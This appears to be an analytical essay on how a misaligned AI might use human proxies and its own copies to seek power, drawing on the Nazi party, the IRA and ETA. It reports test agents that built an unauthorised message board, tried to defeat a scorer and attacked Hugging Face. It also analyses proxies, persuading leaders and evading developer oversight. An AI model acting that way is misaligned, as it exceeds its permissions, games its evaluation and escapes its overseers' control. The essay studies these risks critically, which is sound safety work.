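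Shapiro also models the problem mathematically. A leader knows the politically ideal target, θ, and an operative who doesn't know it must choose where to attack. The operative would prefer θ − d, where d measures how far his preferences differ from the leader's. The leader can send a message about θ, but this makes the government more likely to identify the group.

A simple version shows what the message achieves. Suppose the leader's loss is the square of the distance between the ideal target and the actual one. Without a message, the operative knows only the average value of θ and aims d short of it, so the leader's expected loss is

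Var(θ) + d²

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how unpredictable the ideal target is. If the operative receives a message and believes it, the loss falls to d². The message is therefore worth sending only if Var(θ) is larger than the cost of the extra exposure. It does nothing about d. To reduce that part of the loss, the leader has to reward and punish, which requires knowing who did what. A large d also makes messages harder to believe, because the operative knows that his leader may be shading the facts to steer him.

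Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, describe how seized records badly damaged ETA, the Basque separatist group. On 5 November 1986, French police found a large cache of ETA documents at the Sokoa chair factory. The papers gave a detailed picture of the group's internal organisation, and French and Spanish police used them to carry out a series of raids. Even after this, one of ETA's top leaders was carrying a chart of the group's structure when French police captured him in 1987.

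Shapiro and Siegel explain why groups keep such dangerous records. An attack's success depends heavily on luck, so leaders need a track record to tell an unlucky member from a lazy one. Few people are willing to join and recruiting is risky, so leaders need ways to discipline members without dismissing them. Leaders may also be killed or captured, and anything that only they remember is then lost. In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander sent a written reprimand to an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest.

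This pattern was common in the ninety memoirs Shapiro and Siegel read by people who had taken part in such groups since 1880. Fifty-seven described serious problems caused by members' differing aims, and twenty-five mentioned monitoring that left records useful to the authorities. The sample is uneven, since many Irish militants write memoirs and few Islamists do. Shapiro and Siegel still expect it to understate the amount of record-keeping, because memoirists probably leave out paperwork that would bore readers.

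Some of these reasons for keeping records would matter less to an AI. If it hired people on an open labour market, it could replace a bad worker without a system of graded punishments. Hired workers would also have no zeal for its cause, so it would have less to fear from unauthorised violence than the IRA's leaders did. Workers might still claim to have finished a job they never started, and an AI that could not visit the site would have to rely on their word and their photographs.

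An AI would also find it harder than ETA did to avoid leaving records. ETA chose to keep its papers and could have burned them. An AI's dealings with people normally pass through computers run by its developer, an online platform or a bank, each of which may keep its own logs. The AI would leave these records even when they didn't help it control its proxies. The logs help investigators only if someone reads them, and there may be far more of them than there were papers at Sokoa.

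### What holds people to a cause

Members of the dual-track movements had several reasons to stay loyal. Most believed in the cause. Many IRA volunteers came from republican families, so informing could mean betraying a father or a brother. The Nazi party offered careers, including salaried party posts and seats in parliament, and the Comintern paid full-time officials. Members also feared punishment, since the IRA killed dozens of people it accused of informing.

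Even these ties did not always stop people from informing. Denis Donaldson had been in prison with Bobby Sands and later ran Sinn Féin's office at the Northern Ireland Assembly. In December 2005 he admitted that he had worked for British intelligence for about twenty years.

An AI would have no family ties to draw on and little chance of inspiring lifelong loyalty. It could pay people, but the money would legally belong to someone else, and paying through intermediaries creates another principal–agent problem. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, ask why operatives are short of money in groups that seem to have plenty. They argue that middlemen skim funds because leaders cannot monitor them closely without endangering security. A person who handled an AI's payments would also be tempted to skim.

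It could also persuade people, or make itself so useful that they did not want to lose it. Or it could use people who did not know whom they were serving, as the Comintern did too. In the 1920s and 1930s, the German Communist Willi Münzenberg organised relief committees and congresses for the Comintern, and many of their respectable sponsors did not know the extent of Communist control. But Münzenberg and the people closest to him were believers and party members. A misaligned AI might have no such inner circle, and every person involved might be hired, persuaded, dependent or unaware.

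### Hired workers

A hired worker can lawfully deliver documents, put up posters, attend a meeting or inspect a building. He may also take the money and do nothing, refuse once the task looks suspicious, or tell others about it.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets AI agents hire people, is the clearest attempt to create a market for such work. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that an agent can search for people by location and hourly rate, or post a paid task called a bounty. The site holds the payment until the agent accepts proof of completion.

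In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February. Users had posted 204 through the ordinary website. The other 99, about a third, came through interfaces designed for software, including 47 through a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. As they stress, this does not prove that an AI acted independently, because a person can use the same interfaces or direct an agent that does.

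The posts showed further signs of automation. One account posted twenty bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, some accounts reused nearly identical wording, and a few told workers to send results to an address on the poster's own computer. This is good evidence that software did the posting, but a person with a simple script would leave the same traces. The share of automated posts could also be higher than a third, because software can operate an ordinary website.

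Workers had almost no way to find out whether a person or an AI agent had posted a task, because the site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 posted through the software interfaces. The researchers also found tasks that appeared to involve fraud, impersonation and other abuse. They had direct evidence of human operators misusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of agents exceeding what their owners had approved. In one such case, an account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a programming tool and possibly without the programmer's knowledge.

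Posting a task is easier than getting it done. The bounties drew tens of thousands of applications, but few of the advertised places were filled, and most bounties marked as completed had no record of a hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a bounty to follow an Instagram page, followed it and submitted proof, but nobody accepted his application or paid him.

Reporters had similar trouble finding AI employers. Futurism reported that agents offering work could not be found in the site's early days, and that the usual job there later became holding up signs in public. Becher reports about 590,000 registered workers for 11,300 active bounties in March.

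According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents for five dollars an hour, but none contacted him. He then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him 110 dollars to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He also took a job putting up flyers, but the contact changed the meeting point during his taxi ride and then told him the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task had turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. According to Rogers, human founders were closely directing some of the supposedly autonomous bots.

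It is unclear whether the site had arranged much work by then. Its co-founder Patricia Tani told Becher that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. But Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) reports that the German newspaper Die Zeit found none. A researcher had downloaded the site's unprotected data in February, and every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The newspaper also spoke to three people who said a well-known bot had hired them, and all three admitted they had contacted it first.

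Neither account is ideal evidence. Tani has an interest in the site's success, while Artificial Studio sells AI tools and is summarising another outlet's investigation. The bounty data collected by Mehta and Deshkumar give the sceptics some support, since a bounty could be marked as completed without anyone being hired. Even if four-fifths of the profiles were duplicates, tens of thousands of people may have offered to work for an employer they could not identify. An AI might find applicants easily but have much more trouble getting reliable work from them.

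### Persuaded supporters

A persuaded supporter can vote, donate, speak at a public meeting or write to a representative without being paid. He can also change his mind, argue with the AI's position or discover that he has been misled.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and human experts persuade people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group who had discussed a non-political topic with an AI. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

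The AI won against every group of human persuaders, even though each group except the ordinary laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues they wanted to argue and were paid for research beforehand.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
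| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, study its instructions and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead, measured separately within each study, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards, although the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

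The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The persuasiveness of a conversation also closely tracked the number of checkable factual claims in it, more so than the number of accurate ones.

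The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3 per cent.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A movement needs supporters who stay involved for longer than that. An AI might keep them by talking to them repeatedly, but the experiments did not test whether the effect would build up. Each conversation would also give the supporter another chance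 to notice something wrong.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from risking one's job or freedom. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. IRA recruits often joined through relatives and friends. The experiments are good evidence that AI can change opinions in a short conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit anyone comparable to an IRA volunteer.

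An attempt to persuade someone with authority can fail. In runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent used false identities to press a software maintainer, who decides which changes enter a program, but the maintainer refused. One refusal is not enough to estimate how often such pressure would fail, but an agent that invents extra people still needs the consent of the person in charge. Someone who refuses also knows about the attempt and can warn others.

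### Officials who rely on AI advice

Officials can provide things that hired workers cannot, such as permits, public contracts or changes in regulation. They act under their own legal authority, so even a decision that helps a misaligned AI may look routine. Finding the AI's advice useful may be enough to make them help it, even if they don't share its aims or know that it has any.

Such reliance already exists at the top of government. In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism after he told a newspaper that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. He used them openly, and there was no suggestion that they had a hidden purpose. But the episode shows how an AI could reach a powerful person without bribing him or winning him over to a cause.

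An official may stop serving as an AI's proxy even without deciding to. He may ignore its advice, consult a colleague, use another model or move to a different job. Courts, auditors and journalists may ask him to explain a decision, and colleagues may have information that the AI did not mention. The AI could influence many small choices in its favour, but it could not order him to do anything, and a recommendation that clearly harmed his department would invite scrutiny.

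Habit weakens these checks. An official who has come to trust a system after months of good advice may stop looking for errors. Once he has publicly defended a decision based on that advice, he also has a personal reason not to discover that the advice was bad. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern that a misaligned system might influence the judgements of the people who audit AI. Such an official could be a more valuable proxy than a committed supporter, but the AI would have less control over what he did.

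### Companies that profit from the AI

A company can supply most of the legal standing that an AI lacks. A company that profits from an AI may use its legal rights and political budget to protect the system without knowing that the AI is misaligned. The company would see itself as defending a successful product, and its interests overlap with the AI's as long as both favour keeping the system in use.

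That overlap can end quickly. The company may retrain the system, replace it with a cheaper one or shut it down if it becomes too expensive or dangerous. Because the law holds people and companies responsible for an AI's acts, a serious incident would give the company a strong reason to cooperate with investigators. Employees may also report a problem that their managers would rather hide, though fewer employees will be left to do so if AI takes over their jobs.

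Some of the Nazis' business supporters also had limits to their loyalty. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen gave the party money before 1933 but opposed the war and fled Germany in 1939. By then his defection could do little damage, because Hitler controlled the state and could seize Thyssen's property. A company that turned against its AI would be in a much stronger position than Thyssen was, especially if it controlled the computers the AI ran on.

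### Persuading a few leaders

An AI might not need many proxies if it could influence the right ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a rogue AI would at first depend on human industry for energy and hardware, but that superhuman persuasion could give it great influence where power is concentrated. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, influencing the leaders would be enough, because they can influence everyone below them. For example, an AI might persuade a dictator to advance its goals in return for technological or political advantages. Bengio and colleagues also cite an earlier argument that autocracies lack some checks and balances and so are more likely to take unwarranted risks.

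Hitler's appointment as chancellor gives this argument some historical support, because a few people made it possible for reasons of their own. President Hindenburg refused to appoint him in August 1932 but agreed in January 1933, after the former chancellor Franz von Papen pressed for it with help from Hindenburg's son, Oskar, and chief of staff, Otto Meissner. Papen wanted to return to government and bring down his rival, Chancellor Kurt von Schleicher. He also believed that he could control Hitler in a cabinet with only two other Nazis.

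Hitler, however, could offer them the largest party in parliament. An AI would have to offer something else, and a leader would have good reason to distrust the bargain. Bengio and colleagues argue in the same paper that deals depend on a balance of power, and that an agreement with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over. A dictator who understood this would see that he was helping to create a rival. Papen's mistake suggests that a leader may accept such a bargain anyway if he has an urgent problem and thinks he can control his partner.

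Rivals can make a leader more or less willing to accept an AI's help. A general or party boss who learned that the ruler depended on an AI could use it to discredit him. But a ruler who feared losing power might accept help he would refuse in safer times. Advisers have a more direct reason to resist, since an AI that has the leader's confidence threatens their influence. They can warn him, bring in other experts or restrict the system's access. They can also become the channel for influence, as Hindenburg's advisers did, or keep quiet because the leader punishes unwelcome advice.

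Even a leader whom an AI has persuaded must get other people to obey. In 1999 the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, ordered one of its regional commands to send fighters to the island of Ambon. According to Shapiro, members resisted for several months because they thought the conflict there was political, not religious. A dictator can enforce his orders with police and prisons. An AI that won him over would gain those means of control along with his authority, but it would still face a principal–agent problem at every level below him.

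An AI also has much less room for failure if its plan depends on persuading one ruler. In an election, it could fail to persuade most voters and still change enough votes to matter, but the average result of thousands of conversations is a poor guide to whether a particular ruler will agree. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some people are harder to persuade and that a failed attempt may reveal part of the plan, although they think an AI could reduce this risk by building trust first. A ruler who rejected the approach might be able to have the system shut down. The argument is therefore most convincing for a leader who faces few checks, is in serious difficulty and already trusts the AI's advice.

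### What a proxy could reveal

Someone like Donaldson could inform on a movement for decades because he knew its people and politics. An unwitting proxy might know only that an online account had paid him 25 dollars to photograph a building. He could not reveal the purpose of the task, which nobody had told him, or identify his employer from the label on RentAHuman, so his confession would do much less damage than a senior party member's.

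He would also have much less reason to keep quiet. Rogers owed no loyalty to the agent that kept messaging him, and he wrote about the experience for WIRED. If an AI used many such people, investigators could combine the little that each one knew and compare it with the platform's records. Each extra worker would also add a possible witness and a possible source of delay.

Ignorance also limits what a proxy will do. A person may deliver flowers without asking many questions, but he will probably want an explanation before he breaks the law or risks his career. IRA volunteers accepted such risks because they knew what they were fighting for. An AI that needed the same commitment would have to give its proxy some explanation, and even a false one would give him more to tell the police.

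## Coordination: splits between party and armed wing, and agreement among AI copies

An AI could avoid many of the problems with human proxies by giving as much work as possible to its own copies. The dual-track movements had to rely on politicians for one track and fighters for the other, and their leaders spent much of their time keeping the two groups united.

### Why the two tracks pull apart

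A party that wants votes, allies and the protection of the law needs its armed wing to hold back, at least at politically sensitive times, but the armed wing needs action because idle fighters drift away. Politicians also gain seats and salaries from electoral success, while the fighters are more likely to go to prison or die.

The Nazi party nearly lost its Berlin SA over these tensions. In August 1930, weeks before a national election, Walter Stennes, who commanded the SA in Berlin and eastern Germany, demanded more money for his men and places for SA leaders on the party's list of candidates. When Hitler refused to put them on the list, Stennes's men stopped guarding party meetings and stormed the party's Berlin office. Hitler hurried to the city, toured the bars where SA men gathered, promised them money from a levy on party members and made himself supreme commander of the SA.

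The settlement lasted seven months. After his oath in Leipzig that September, Hitler had to show that he would keep to legal means. On 28 March 1931, President Hindenburg issued an emergency decree that tightened police control of political meetings, and Hitler ordered the SA to obey it. Stennes objected to the legal course, and his men, many of them unemployed, resented the party's spending on its Munich mansion. Hitler dismissed him, and on 1 April the Berlin SA occupied the party office again. This revolt collapsed within days, partly because Stennes had no money to keep his followers, and the party expelled hundreds of men.

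Irish republicans split three times, and a step towards ordinary politics triggered each split. In December 1969, the IRA's leaders persuaded a convention to drop abstentionism, the policy of refusing to take any parliamentary seats they won. Their opponents left to form the Provisional IRA and walked out of Sinn Féin's conference a month later. They also blamed the old leadership for the riots of that August. As Malgrem explains in *Desynchronized Irish Republican Political Strategy*, many people thought the old IRA had completely failed to protect Catholic districts of Belfast.

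The Provisionals kept abstentionism, and by the 1980s it was holding back their party in the Republic of Ireland. *Between Ballots and Bullets* (Duhart, 2017) describes how Gerry Adams and his allies ended it. In 1985, Sinn Féin's conference voted 181 to 161 against even debating the policy. The following year, the leaders took the question to an IRA convention first and presented it as a military matter, arguing that an Irish government dependent on Sinn Féin's votes would probably ignore IRA supply operations on its territory. Three-quarters of the convention agreed. IRA members and released prisoners then attended the party conference with orders to support the change, which passed 429 to 161. The movement's founding leaders left with a small following, and their new armed wing, the Continuity IRA, kept its existence secret until 1994 for fear of reprisals.

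The third split followed the ceasefire of July 1997. The IRA's Army Council, the seven-member body that directed the armed campaign, declared the ceasefire despite objections from the larger Army Executive. To enter peace talks, Sinn Féin had to accept rules that included disarming paramilitary groups. Members of the Executive proposed that party leaders who signed the rules should give up their IRA membership. A convention backed the leaders with 60 to 70 per cent of the vote, and the IRA's quartermaster general left with six members of the Executive to found the Real IRA. Duhart dates this convention to 1998, though most accounts place it in October 1997.

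Malgrem concludes that electoral politics and armed struggle were never complementary, and that each grew stronger by weakening the other. Sinn Féin lost sixteen council seats in 1989 and Adams lost his parliamentary seat in 1992, which gives this view some support because IRA violence put off voters the party needed. But much the same people led the party and the IRA, so the two were not necessarily rivals throughout.

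### Central control in Ireland and the Basque Country

Duhart attributes the small size of the later Irish splits to this shared leadership. The Army Council controlled both the IRA and Sinn Féin, and the party's leaders reputedly sat on it. Martin McGuinness held senior posts in both organisations, while Adams has always denied belonging to the IRA. The British and Irish governments could therefore expect the IRA to honour an agreement they made with the party. Adams's group also negotiated in secret and brought the peace proposal to the rest of the Council only after most of the groundwork was done.

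Fighters still needed action under central control, so after the ceasefires the IRA kept its members busy by having them beat alleged drug dealers and petty criminals. According to Duhart, the British and Irish authorities accepted this as a way to demobilise the fighters gradually. The IRA also threatened people who joined or supported the Real IRA.

In the Basque Country, ETA favoured what it called "organic separation" between itself and the movement's political groups. Activists repeatedly rejected attempts to create a common leadership, and from the late 1990s Spanish courts banned the organisations that tried. The main party, Herri Batasuna (later Batasuna), could negotiate but could not commit ETA to anything, which gave ETA a veto over its allies' plans.

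ETA used this veto twice. During ETA's 1998 ceasefire, the party's electoral coalition won 18 per cent of the vote in the Basque parliamentary election and allied with moderate nationalists. ETA ended the ceasefire the next year, and the moderates withdrew from the alliance. Before the next attempt at peace, ETA agreed to discuss only its own disbandment with the Spanish government and leave political questions to the parties. But in November 2006 it pressed Batasuna to rewrite a draft agreement and demand that the neighbouring region of Navarre join the Basque autonomous community. In December it bombed a car park at Madrid airport, killing two people, but maintained that its ceasefire was still in force.

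Duhart argues that the two states' laws also mattered, because Spain prosecuted ETA's non-violent allies while the United Kingdom concentrated on the IRA's ordinary members, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of central control. Batasuna might have had more influence over ETA if the courts had let it organise freely. Central control also had less effect in Ireland than it may appear to, because politicians and fighters still disagreed. However, the politicians could overrule the fighters without losing most of the IRA.

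### The argument that copies would agree

A misaligned AI might not need an Army Council. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that even AIs no more capable than humans could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated. He assumes that training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training would then be enough for

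10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

of running time. The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while waiting for a chance to act together. He compares them to a population on the eve of a revolution, which avoids isolated, doomed attacks and waits for a real chance of victory. Meanwhile, the AIs' good behaviour encourages people to run more of them. This dual-track strategy depends on hundreds of millions of actors holding back until the right moment, whereas Hitler could not get that degree of discipline from the Berlin SA.

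Karnofsky assumes that discipline. He asks what would happen if AIs coordinated against humanity and leaves aside why they would. He says little about how they would do it, only that there seem to be many options, such as emailing each other. The usual argument is that copies will agree because they have the same weights and therefore the same goals, can communicate easily, and have no careers to compete over. Each of these reasons has weaknesses.

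Copies of a model with the same weights begin with the same dispositions, but what they do also depends on their instructions and what they have read. A copy advising a ministry and a copy testing a company's network would see different evidence about whether it was time to act. They could share an aim and still disagree about timing, as Shapiro found with underground members who received different information from their leaders. A developer may also retrain the model for one job and not for another, which would make the copies' weights differ.

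AI copies whose goals have the same wording can still conflict if each goal refers to the copy that has it. Kant tells a story about King Francis I of France, who said that he and the Emperor Charles V agreed perfectly, since both wanted Milan. Similarly, if two copies each want to complete "my task", one can succeed while the other fails. Copies that want the world to be the same way don't have this conflict, because their goal is met whichever copy brings it about. The case for expecting copies to agree depends on misaligned AIs having impersonal goals of this kind, and training that rewards each run for its own result might not produce them.

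Copies of an AI could exchange messages far faster than members of an underground movement, but usually over computers that their developer controls. The developer might read the messages, or pretend to be a copy and ask about the plan. Critics of takeover scenarios argue more broadly that most methods AIs could use to build trust in one another, such as inspecting each other's inner workings, would also help humans oversee them.

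AI copies have no rival careers, and no salary, seat in parliament or family to protect. This is the clearest difference from the human movements, and it would prevent disputes like the one over candidate lists that set off the first Stennes revolt. Copies might still compete for computing time, or for whatever their training rewarded.

Karnofsky's scenario also includes AIs run by different companies. In reply to the idea of a balance of power, he says the important comparison is between the total resources of AIs and those of humans. His reply holds only if the AIs side with one another. A rival company's model would have been trained differently, and the company might be using it to watch for attacks.

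### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents, most of them copies of one model, coordinated without permission. The AI developer OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software through a specified weakness. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

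About 1,200 agents found a way to use a shared software service as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of those 700 were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. So different models cooperated, although both came from the same developer and were working on the same kind of test.

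In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces this way of communicating back to May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a file it could not reach. The company received an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Even when developers can read agents' messages, they may not do so, or may miss their importance.

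Many agents had impossible tasks because the specified weakness could not be used to break into the software. They looked for a general way to fool the program that scored the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the answers, saying the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material and solutions relevant to their tasks. Both accounts connect the attack with passing the test, and neither describes a longer-term bid for power. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

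Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents joined anyway because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. OpenAI also states that it trained the research model while agents were already using an improvised message board. The agents may therefore have cooperated because of this training and not because they had the same weights.

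Many of the 500 or so agents that used the board but took no part in the attack may not have been running when it took place, so their absence does not show dissent. The 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began are a better guide. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined, some perhaps only briefly, which leaves at most about fifty that stayed out. At least one agent refused after judging the activity malicious. Much less is known about the others, which may have objected, been busy with something else or stopped running.

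**Sacrifice and self-interest.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help the rest. Few human movements could count on such help from members who had known each other for hours. But the agents still cared about their own results. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, and pressured some by arguing that they had already lost their chance of a valid score. One agent proposed a risky experiment but held back from a bolder version because it might fail its own task. A few agents traded favours. This is roughly what one would expect if each agent wanted to complete its own task and was also fairly strongly inclined to help others.

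The agents developed their own chain of command. One of them handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed the work on. They also had rules for ownership, holds and vetoes, which sometimes worked. One agent that wanted to replace another's missing file announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed about forty seconds for a veto on a riskier proposal and went ahead when none arrived. An agent's veto worked only if other agents saw it in time and chose to respect it, whereas ETA's veto gave it real power because ETA could return to violence and wreck the talks.

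Although they had the same weights, the agents also had trouble telling who had sent a message and whether to trust it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Investigators found 429 signed messages from at least nineteen agents, but in one case an agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

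The agents' most revealing error was a shared mistake about the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They did not submit the codes because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting what they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the supposed check and attacked another company in the process.

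In a human group of this size, somebody might have tried the obvious solution out of laziness or doubt. The agents had read the same paper and interpreted it the same way, and newcomers then got the same conclusion from the board. The agents shared both weights and messages, so the incident does not show how much each contributed to the mistake.

Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, because there was far too much material for three people to read. They found that these copies often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reviewing, and they worry that the summaries exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They noticed no case of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. The analysis copies helped uncover other copies' misconduct, which suggests that a different assignment can change what a copy does.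 But in one case the write-up did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Developers who use copies of a model to check each other would have the same reason for caution.

### How well groups of agents work

The Hugging Face agents were unusually persistent, but multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task, have done less well in controlled studies. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular open-source systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found failure rates of between 41 and 87 per cent. They identified fourteen types of failure from more than 1,600 records of runs and sorted these types into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking of results. Agents withheld information that others needed, ignored what another agent had told them or failed to ask when an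 instruction was unclear. The agents in such systems commonly all run on the same model, so having the same weights does not prevent misunderstandings.

Adding more agents does not always help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. A central coordinator improved performance by about 81 per cent on a financial task that the agents could split into parallel parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Errors grew 17-fold when the agents worked independently, and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

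These results resemble Duhart's finding about central control, but the reason is different. The Army Council settled disputes between people who wanted different things, while the coordinator in the experiment caught mistakes made by agents with the same assignment. Copies may therefore need some central direction even if they agree completely about their goals. Central direction also makes a group easier to disrupt, because an opponent has fewer targets to remove. On 12 July a large share of the Hugging Face agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that investigators had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply.

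Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested more directly whether models cooperate with themselves. They used a public goods game, in which each player decides how many points to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own points. Four models played repeated rounds under two conditions, told either that they were playing against another AI agent or that they were playing against themselves. Telling models they were playing against themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated, but did not always increase it.

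A small game with points is very different from a takeover, and all three studies used models older than those in the Hugging Face incident. Newer models will probably make fewer simple communication mistakes. The results are still evidence against assuming that copies will cooperate merely because they are copies. Karnofsky's scenario depends on that assumption, but he does not defend it.

### Running both tracks with one model

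If an AI's copies did share an impersonal goal, they would avoid some of the disputes that split the movements. Copies on the lawful track would have no seats to protect, copies on the unlawful track would have no grievance about pay, and neither group would need to put its own survival first. Adams needed years of preparation before he could end abstentionism, whereas an AI's copies might all accept a change of plan as soon as they saw good reasons for it.

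Copies might also be less likely to inform on one another. As an invented example, suppose a movement has 700 members, each with an independent one per cent chance of going to the police. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If 700 copies would all make the same decision, with a one per cent chance of deciding to inform, the chance that nobody does is 99 per cent. Real copies would fall somewhere in between. At Hugging Face, most agents joined but at least one refused, and an agent that refuses might also report the others.

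The same uniformity makes hedging less effective. A second route to power adds most when it would fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose that an AI makes n attempts. Each has a chance q of failing for reasons of its own, and there is also a chance s that one shared flaw ruins all of them. The chance that every attempt fails is then

s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

If ten attempts each have a 50 per cent chance of failing and share no flaw, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every attempt fail raises this to about 20 per cent, and more attempts cannot bring it below that. The Hugging Face agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was a shared flaw, since it affected hundreds of agents and adding more would not have corrected it.

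Hedging also requires some copies to stay on the lawful track while others act. When news of a way into Hugging Face appeared on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. A similar rush would be a serious failure of discipline for an AI with two tracks, because the copies doing lawful work would abandon or endanger the positions they had built. Stennes's men rebelled because they disagreed with their leaders about force, but copies could ruin the lawful track by agreeing too readily that it was time to act.

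Flaws shared by copies of an AI also help developers. If a developer finds a situation that leads one copy to reveal its aims, the same situation will probably lead the others to do so, at least until they learn of it or their instructions change. By contrast, recruiting Denis Donaldson gave British intelligence no leverage over other republicans.

An AI could reduce these risks by using a different model for each track, but this might help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A less similar model's mistakes would be more independent, but it would also be less likely to share the AI's goals. The AI would then have to bargain with it, watch it and worry about betrayal, much as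 Batasuna had to with ETA.

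## Speed: fast machines and slow political institutions

AI copies that agreed on a plan could carry out parts of it very quickly, and writers on AI risk often count speed among an AI's main advantages. The dual-track movements took years to reach office and spent most of that time waiting for other people.

### How long the movements took

Hitler refounded the Nazi party on 27 February 1925 and became chancellor on 30 January 1933, nearly eight years later. By most accounts, he had settled on the electoral route before he left prison, so choosing a strategy took almost none of this time. But Germans had elected a new Reichstag in December 1924 and did not elect another until May 1928, when the party won 2.6 per cent of the vote. It won 18.3 per cent in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of people out of work.

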